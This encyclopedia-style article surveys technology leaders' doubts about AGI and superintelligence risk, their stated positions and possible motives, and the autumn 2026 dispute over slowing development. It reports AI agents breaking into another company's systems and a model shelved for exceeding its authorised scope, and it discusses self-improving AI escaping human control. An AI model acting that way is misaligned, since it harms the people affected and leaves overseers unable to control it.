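# Technology leaders' doubts about autonomous general AI, and the concern about superintelligence

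## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental tasks. For more than two decades, founders, executives and chief scientists of technology companies have disagreed in public about whether anyone is close to building it and whether it would be dangerous. The dispute reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said there was zero chance of the world ending by 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest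 foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) describes him as the chief opponent of such warnings.

In this dispute, a technology leader is a founder, executive, chief scientist or senior engineer of a technology company. Technology leaders take every side, and most have money or reputation at stake. Academics supplied many of the ideas, and a few people have been both academics and technology leaders. Yann LeCun, for example, is a university professor who was also chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

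### The terms

Most AI in daily use is narrow. A satellite-navigation app finds a good route to the airport, but it cannot book the flight. An *autonomous* system can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing or correcting each one. If a family told an autonomous general system that they were moving from Leeds to Lyon in August, it would find a flat, negotiate with removal firms, fill in the residence papers, notice that the new school requires vaccination records, and rearrange everything if the lorry broke down.

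Autonomy and generality are separate properties. A driverless taxi has a good deal of autonomy but almost no generality. A chatbot can answer questions on subjects from tenancy law to algebra, but a person has to prompt it each time.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. People often treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but someone may expect machines to equal a competent accountant and still doubt that they will far surpass the best mathematicians. The usual argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence relies on the *intelligence explosion*, the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off ever faster improvement. Older texts call the result the *singularity*.

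The present argument centres on *large language models* (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and reason. The model reads and writes text in units called *tokens*, which are often parts of words. *Scaling* means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters. An *AI agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, that carries out multi-step tasks. A *world model* is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A parent relies on one when she moves a glass back from the edge of the table before her toddler gets there. The two sides disagree about, among other things, whether language models acquire anything like a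 world model from text.

AGI is the least clearly defined of these terms. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.' But no one can agree* that it has no universally accepted definition, and the choice of definition can reverse the answer to whether it has been achieved. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." TechSpot reported that Fridman had asked him about a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Less than a month earlier Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online-teaching company Coursera and was the founding lead of the research group Google Brain, had said that AGI was "many decades away". He meant AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. His examples, which PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* relayed from a magazine interview,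 were learning to drive a truck and writing a doctoral thesis. A program could conceivably pass Fridman's test but fail Ng's because it couldn't learn to drive a truck. Ng also complained that some businesses had pushed less stringent definitions.

Some people have proposed measurable criteria for AGI. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels in which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a judge try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. None of these proposals has displaced the others, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the speaker says what would count as AGI.

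### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about AGI often combine three questions: whether it is near, whether present methods (chiefly the scaling and further training of language models) can produce it, and whether it would be dangerous. A *feasibility sceptic* doubts that AGI is near or that present methods can produce it. A *risk sceptic* doubts that advanced AI would threaten human survival or control, regardless of when it might arrive. A person can be either kind of sceptic, both or neither.

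Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that AI can do harm, and risk sceptics often say so. Huang says that development must never come at the expense of safety, and Ng says that engineers have important work to do in keeping AI systems in check. The dispute is about the further claim that people could lose control of advanced AI altogether, or die out because of it, which the sceptics reject. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, noted that one recital of the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm: cyberattacks, disinformation and easier access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as failures of control and models that copy themselves.

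Ng thinks AGI is decades away, and he also doubts that it is dangerous. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, researching how to get AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). Hubinger's estimate is more than a million times higher than Ng's, even though it covers a decade rather than a century, and neither man derived his figure from a measurement.

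LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, and he does not fear that result. But he holds that scaling language models will not achieve it, because a system needs a world model that text alone does not supply. In February 2026 he complained of "overblown expectations" and described AGI as still years away, though that is a shorter wait than Ng expects (Capacity, *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away*, 2026).

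Huang mainly rejects the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. He has described general AI as nearer than many of the people he criticises have, if one accepts the definition that Fridman offered him.

Amodei holds that powerful AI is near and dangerous, and his company, Anthropic, builds it by scaling and training language models. Anthropic has told the US government to expect systems that match or exceed top human experts as early as late 2026 or early 2027, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. Amodei and Ng worked together earlier in their careers, so their disagreement can hardly be because only one of them has seen the technology.

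The position of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist rather than a company executive, is the clearest example of concern that does not depend on a predicted date for AGI. He did not claim that AGI was close, and he expected it to require further breakthroughs. But he argued that work on controlling machines more capable than people should begin immediately, because it might itself take decades and nobody could promise that the problem would be solved before AGI arrived.

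| | Is AGI near? | Can present methods reach it? | Does it threaten human survival or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | No, many decades away | His doubt is mainly about distance | No |
| Yann LeCun | Not yet, still years away | Not by scaling language models | No |
| Jensen Huang | Already here, on Fridman's definition | Yes, by implication | No |
| Stuart Russell | Did not claim so | Expected to need further breakthroughs | Yes, unless researchers solve the control problem |
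| Dario Amodei | Yes | Largely yes | Yes, without stronger safeguards |

Every combination of views on how near AGI is and how dangerous it would be has defenders. The question of method is more closely tied to nearness. If present methods are enough to produce AGI, the trend in their performance gives some basis for a forecast. Otherwise AGI requires a new invention, and its timing can't be predicted from a trend. LeCun could be right that language models will not lead to AGI, and AGI could still arrive soon by another method.

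### The idea the sceptics were answering

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that most writers date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build one within the twentieth century. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was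 more pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that it would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and company founder, forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on control rather than dates in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

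Sceptics have disputed nearly every step of Good's argument. First, someone has to build the initial machine, and there are doubts about how soon and by what method that could happen. More intelligence then has to speed up design, which might instead be limited by experiments, factories or money. Each improvement also has to make enough further improvement possible. If every gain leads to another of the same size, the process continues, but if each leads to one only half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. The dispute over danger begins with Good's proviso that the machine be docile, which he assumed in passing and Bostrom spent much of a book examining.

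Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever become conscious.

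### What could settle it

A technology leader's public statements are evidence of what that person believes or would like others to believe. Nvidia's chips power the language models that Huang defends, and Amodei sells a model of the kind he warns about. Such motives are a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but they do not make it false.

Arguments about mechanism, such as the claim that self-improvement must slow down or that text cannot teach a model how the physical world behaves, can show what would have to be true for AGI to arrive. Their conclusions depend on their premises, and they seldom yield a date. Tests are more concrete. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, shows what a particular system did under particular conditions. A low score is out of date once there is a better system, and a high score may not carry over to work that the test left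 out. One measure intended to be closer to real work is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself spends on them.

Cars, robots and office agents in commercial use face conditions that no benchmark fully reproduces, such as bad weather and impatient customers. Their record is good evidence about reliability but weaker evidence about what machines can do at their best, because law, cost and habit also hold back adoption. Dated predictions and wagers are useful because they can be proved wrong. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed, though a missed date doesn't show whether the forecaster was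 wrong about the outcome or only about the timing. Surveys of researchers, forecasters and executives measure the spread of informed opinion, but the answers change with the wording of the question.

Evidence about danger is the hardest to weigh, because the event in dispute has not happened and nobody could study it afterwards. Lesser incidents have happened, including one in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The break-in shows that agents can do harm outside the bounds their operators meant to set. NDTV Profit reported that Ng sees in it "engineering problems to be solved", much as aviation engineers made aircraft safer by finding one fault after another. The comparison holds as long as people can still find and correct the faults, and Russell and Amodei think people may lose that ability.

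## What technology leaders have said, and what they stood to gain

### Doubts on the record

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, ran a special report on the singularity and asked technologists and scholars whether they believed in it. Zorpette and Horgan (2008) opened the report with *The Singularity*, in which Horgan complained that the idea was religious rather than scientific. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel who had predicted in 1965 that chips would keep getting denser, replied that he was a sceptic. He thought a singularity unlikely, "at least for a long time", and admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. The only reason he offered was that people can manipulate their fingers, and he could not see machines matching that dexterity even if they became intellectually more capable than humans. So he was willing to imagine most of what people now call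 superintelligence. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, omits his hedges and presents him as arguing that a singularity is unlikely ever to occur.

Other sceptics in the issue had different doubts. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the hand-held computer maker Palm, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. He ruled out only runaway growth, because it would need runaway amounts of energy, matter and time. Rodney Brooks, then a professor at MIT and chief technical officer of the robot maker iRobot, strongly suspected that AGI would not arrive before 2030. He also saw no reason to fear it, since he expected people to build the same technology into their own bodies. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life and said that we would have seen it by now, but its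 absence showed only that it had not happened yet. Gordon Bell of Microsoft Research broadly accepted the idea.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined the doubters in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, arguing that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. After him, the best-known doubts came mostly in interviews, and the speakers gave fewer reasons. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke to *WIRED*, and Huang to *The New Yorker*. LeCun gave his view of scaling to the news agency AFP, whose article *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025) contrasted it with company heads' forecasts. In autumn 2026, Ng appeared on Bloomberg TV and Huang on CBS. Hong (2026) covered Huang's interview at length in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. LeCun posted on X, and NDTV reproduced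 the post in full in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Doubt about | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Gordon Moore, Intel | A singularity is unlikely for a long time | Nearness | Zorpette and Horgan |
| June 2008 | Jeff Hawkins, Palm | Smarter machines will come, but no runaway growth | The intelligence explosion only | Zorpette and Horgan |
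| June 2008 | Rodney Brooks, iRobot | No AGI before 2030, and nothing to fear from it | Nearness and danger | Zorpette and Horgan |
| October 2011 | Paul Allen, Microsoft | The singularity is not near | Nearness | *MIT Technology Review* |
| March 2015 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | Fearing killer robots is like fearing overpopulation on Mars | Nearness, and so danger | Conference talk |
| 2016 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Danger | Interview |
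| 2018 | Jeff Bezos, Amazon | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" | Danger | Public remarks |
| June 2023 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast | Danger | *WIRED* |
| November 2023 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI is only "processing data" | Danger | *The New Yorker* |
| February 2025 | Yann LeCun, Meta | Scaling language models will not give human-level AI | Method | Barfield |
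| September 2026 | Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI | Extinction warnings are more science fiction than science | Danger | Constantin |
| September 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | A "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 | Danger | Hong |
| November 2026 | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Superintelligence that cannot drive is "rather strange" | Whether it has arrived | NDTV |

In these thirteen well-known remarks, which are not a random sample, the early doubters mostly questioned whether the technology was coming, while from 2016 most questioned whether anyone should fear it. Commercial interests could explain much of this shift. Moore had no AI product to defend in 2008, whereas by 2023 Nadella and Huang ran companies that profited when people believed AI was powerful but had nothing to gain if people feared it.

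Several of these statements come with no evidence. Huang did give a reason, telling *The New Yorker* that he knew how the technology worked, so there was "nothing there", any more than in a microwave oven. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, said almost the opposite in 2024. He said engineers grow these systems rather than make them, and are left asking what is going on inside. Huang knows how the chips carry out the arithmetic, but that does not explain why a trained model gives one answer and not another.

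In a more specific post on 22 November 2026, LeCun noted that nobody had built a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the car companies have billions of hours of recordings. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers. If superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually every field, LeCun's examples count against the claim that it has arrived. Like Moore's similar remark about fingers eighteen years earlier, they leave open how far a machine might surpass people at work done on a screen.

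### Changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, had long believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he said he no longer thought so, and he left Google. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, includes the remark in a long list of dated quotations by industry figures and scientists. The dates are useful, but the selection is one-sided. For example, ControlAI quotes Jeff Bezos telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that even specialised AI could produce terribly destructive weapons, but omits his statement in the same interview that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them.

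Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, supported regulating AI before he became known for his alarm about it. In January 2022 he argued that governments should start regulating AI as they had regulated aircraft and chemicals, because nobody knew how fast it would advance. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and then a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By April 2024 he was saying that nobody knew how to build a system that would not turn against people.

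Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. After new chatbots appeared in late 2022, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the danger of AI, but LeCun did not, so expertise in neural networks doesn't determine a person's view of the danger. The two changes of mind do show that progress came earlier than some of the people best placed to anticipate it had expected.

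Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once treated superintelligence as a fantasy and now treats it as a product, though he remains sceptical of the risks. He dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2016 but later made superintelligence a company goal. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, at the centre of Meta's AI work. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence", meaning AI that serves individuals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). The low end of Meta's planned capital spending for the year rose from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

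Microsoft followed a similar course. A little over two years after Nadella's interview with *WIRED*, the company set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes his stated aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people. Suleyman was less relaxed than Nadella had been, saying in November 2025 that people must avoid at all costs any system that can improve itself endlessly and adopt its own purposes.

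Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has gone back and forth on how dangerous superintelligence would be. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", but that November he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. In June 2025 he announced that "the takeoff has started", and when asked that October whether he still regarded superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind, he said yes. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* described the language of a later statement as much softer than that of June 2025. His tone has changed so often that almost any theory of his motives fits some of these dates, so the timing is weak evidence that the calmer statements were concessions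 to investors or that the alarmed ones were advertising.

Dario Amodei has been more consistent. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI and before he founded Anthropic, he said he could see no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. In October 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

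### The quarrel over pace in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 set off the latest round of statements. His post reached 150 million views, Constantin reported, and within days technology workers were parodying it, replacing its line about extinction with absurd claims. On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that AI might advance faster than researchers could learn to understand and control it. He proposed independent evaluators inside the leading companies, common safety standards and international cooperation. Altman had earlier argued that regulation would hold AI companies back, but he now wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He also supported giving outside evaluators access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's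 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and called on governments to work with them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

Huang refused, but he told CBS that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should" and put engineers to work on safety and verification. He rejected the public alarm and the demand for new rules. President Trump similarly said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI. A month later, in Berlin, Huang called the warnings "cheap" and "made up". Ng dismissed them on 17 September as a revival of an old publicity campaign. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and he cited Meta's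 decision to hold back its own model, Muse.

Zuckerberg's example bears on the central disagreement, whether each company's own caution is enough. Suppose two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, but whichever slowed down alone would lose its customers to the other. Each has a reason to keep going, even if both would prefer to slow down. Amodei and Altman think the industry is in roughly that position and needs shared rules to get out of it. Meta's delay shows that a company will sometimes hold back without such rules. But a company has a commercial reason to withhold a model whose faults would hurt its customers and reputation, and much less reason to withhold one because of a danger that falls on everyone.

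On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, by working with the company's model Claude. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) reported that proof-checking programs had accepted all of the proof's roughly 17.4 million lines, but mathematicians could not yet explain why the theorem was true. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds AI models, welcomed the world to the singularity. LeCun's post about driving was a reply to Musk.

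Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, responded very differently from his employer. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on 22 November. He reasoned that the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than AI research, so models able to help prove it will be able to automate that research and improve themselves. He found it hard to imagine people controlling such a process if it were unconstrained. The first step of his argument assumes that all tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. A computer can check each line of a formal proof and reject errors immediately, whereas testing a new idea for training a model requires an experiment that takes time and chips. Wang partly allowed for this by listing experimentation among the remaining obstacles, along with specialised know-how and what he called plumbing.

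In March 2025, before he joined Meta, Wang had already warned that a state crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. But Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. After the outcry, Wang wrote that the path he feared was "not inevitable", citing the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's wish for most computing power to serve customers instead of self-improving AI.

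On 30 November, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development in a second essay, and he asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore also reported that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve later ones.

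Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argued that people could lose control of even a system perfectly aligned with its makers' aims.

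OpenAI's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N]. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same test text and adjusts for the different ways models divide text into tokens. But it compares models with one another and does not measure how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

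*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman also left open where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Landymore thought the head of one of the biggest AI companies worrying about AI moving too fast belonged in a satirical newspaper. Altman and Brockman's answer to that was that a company that stops alone falls behind and changes little. That is a fair answer, but it would be more convincing if they had named the point at which OpenAI would stop if others did too.

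### What the alarmed stand to gain

Ng has accused the industry of self-interest for years. In October 2023 he said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that he wanted "thoughtful regulation" but thought that requiring a licence to build AI would crush innovation. That December he told a US Senate forum that big companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. NDTV Profit reported that in New Delhi on 22 October 2026 he listed three motives: publicity, investment, and regulation that blocks rivals.

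The first motive exists, since talk of the end of the world attracts attention. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock-market debuts. But Coxon's post attacked the company he was leaving, and The Next Web, which Constantin cites, found that the people who followed him imitated one another without coordinating.

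Ng argues that a company claiming its product could wipe out humanity persuades investors that the product is powerful. That may well be true of some investors, but the same claim also gives them reason to worry that a government might halt the work or that the company might have to stop it, neither of which raises the value of a share. The alarm also did not begin as a way to sell current products. Altman wrote his warning in February 2015, before he had an AI company, and Amodei gave his in 2017, before he founded his own.

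The charge about regulation is harder to dismiss, because rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. If every developer had to pay $10 million for audits, the cost of a billion-dollar model would rise by 1 per cent and the cost of a $20 million model by 50 per cent. The economist Bruce Yandle called the coalitions that form around such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws against Sunday alcohol sales that suited both preachers and illegal sellers. In his account, the Baptists may be sincere, but the bootleggers profit either way. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023.

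The policies companies have proposed and opposed are better evidence than guesses about their motives. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for oversight of the most powerful systems. But it proposed exempting less capable systems, which a start-up could afford to build, from licences and audits, as AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* noted. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies eager for binding rules would more likely have supported it, though a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. Ng's complaint is stronger where a rule would cover free models near the frontier, because developers can't monitor what people do with a model once they have downloaded it.

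Huang's version is vaguer. He told CBS that warnings from the people who build AI made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but then said he did not know what their motives were. He inferred a hidden motive because he could not see an open one. He also claimed that the companies were really asking for relief from existing laws. A new federal statute could do that if it overrode stricter state laws or gave companies a defence in court. But Hong reports no example from Huang, and Amodei's proposals of 30 November would add legal duties.

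Some academics criticize both the hopes and the fears about AGI. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender regard AGI as a vague term that helps executives raise capital and avoid accountability. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the definition of AGI to $100 billion in profit. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at Darmstadt, told AFP that companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". In his paraphrase, the companies claim that the technology is so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them.

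Hanna and Bender are right that an elastic term suits people who are raising money, and Huang's use of Fridman's definition is a good example of that elasticity. But even in 2025, they relied too heavily on their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Predicting words is how the models produce their output, and it doesn't limit what that output can be, as the machine-checked proof of November 2026 showed.

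Hinton replied to Ng in 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and called this a "data point" that did not fit the conspiracy theory. Musk replied that the risk came from giant computer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". Musk had founded his own AI company that year, so his reply does little to rebut a charge of self-interest. Hinton's reply is a stronger rebuttal because it shows that a leading scientist could reach the alarming conclusion without a company's interest behind him, though other people may still repeat his warning for profit.

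### What the doubters stand to gain

By Ng's test, Huang has a motive at least as large. He owns about 3.6 per cent of Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). The company has invested billions of dollars in young AI companies that buy its chips. Many on Wall Street criticised this as circular financing, but Huang answered that Nvidia was financing genuine demand. A slowdown in training would reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of those investments. Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned less than two weeks later, and the company's shares rose 31.5 per cent on the day he came back.

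The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that as early as 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun. According to Metz, he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. If Metz is right, at least one executive tried to quieten the alarm for fear of regulation, the reverse of Ng's charge that others spread it to obtain regulation. Meta later gave away many of its language models, which strict licensing could have made impossible.

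Ng also has something to lose from licensing. He teaches AI through his company DeepLearning.AI and starts new AI companies through his venture business AI Fund, and both do better when capable models are cheap and open to all. These interests are public, and someone who believed AI to be safe and useful would naturally choose such work.

After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop world models as an alternative to language models, so he now stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. But he voiced his doubts before he founded the company, and they did not help his employer at the time. In February 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist and Meta was spending heavily on language models, he told AFP that scaling would not reach human-level AI.

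Many others may also have formed their views before choosing their jobs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about the power of present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. If he is right, the match between their beliefs and their jobs is not a sign of dishonesty. Academics who doubt the techniques would tend to stay away from those companies. Agreement within either group is still weaker evidence than the number of people suggests, because their judgements are not independent.

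### What costly acts show

Warnings are easy to give, so it is natural to look at what people give up. An act is evidence of sincerity to the extent that sincere people are more likely to do it than insincere people. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a researcher believes his own warning. If one in ten sincere researchers in his position would resign, but only one in a hundred insincere ones would, his resignation should raise the listener's odds that he is sincere to ten to one.

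Hinton's departure from Google passes this test moderately well. He gave up a position, but he was 75 and already famous. Coxon probably risked more, since NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before the shares in his pay were his to keep. Resigning can bring a person useful attention, but few people plan a career around warning that their industry may kill everyone.

Corporate delays are more ambiguous. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed its pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. A company with no fear of extinction would still want to protect its most valuable asset from theft. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what its leaders called "a real competitive cost", though the only public estimate of that cost is their own. It also shelved the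 planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An assistant that exceeds its instructions is alarming to anyone who expects much more powerful successors, but it is also a defective product, so both Amodei and Ng could approve of withholding it.

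Meta also delayed a model, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects the case for a general slowdown. We can therefore infer from a delay that a company saw some problem that it thought justified waiting, but not whether its leaders expect people to lose control of AI. Meta's capital spending shows that Zuckerberg expects AI to be worth a great deal of money, but he could expect that whether or not it was safe.

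Even the clearest sacrifice is mainly evidence about the person who makes it. Coxon may be entirely sincere and still be wrong. His sincerity is evidence of danger only to the extent that informed people are more likely to become alarmed when the danger is real, and the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun suggests that this link is weak.

A speaker's self-interest is a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it is not evidence that the testimony is false. If Huang would call the warnings baseless whether or not they were, his saying so should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. Nor should Amodei's warnings, if he would issue them in either case. It would be a mistake to lower the estimate because Amodei has something to sell, or to raise it because Huang does. Ng's belief that AGI is decades away and LeCun's belief that language models cannot reach it rest on reasons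 that anyone can check without knowing who pays them.

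## Arguments that understanding and self-improvement will be slow

### The complexity brake

Unlike most of the doubters, Paul Allen published a complete argument. In October 2011, he and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" to rebut Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument premise by premise. Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, so faster chips alone will not produce it. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

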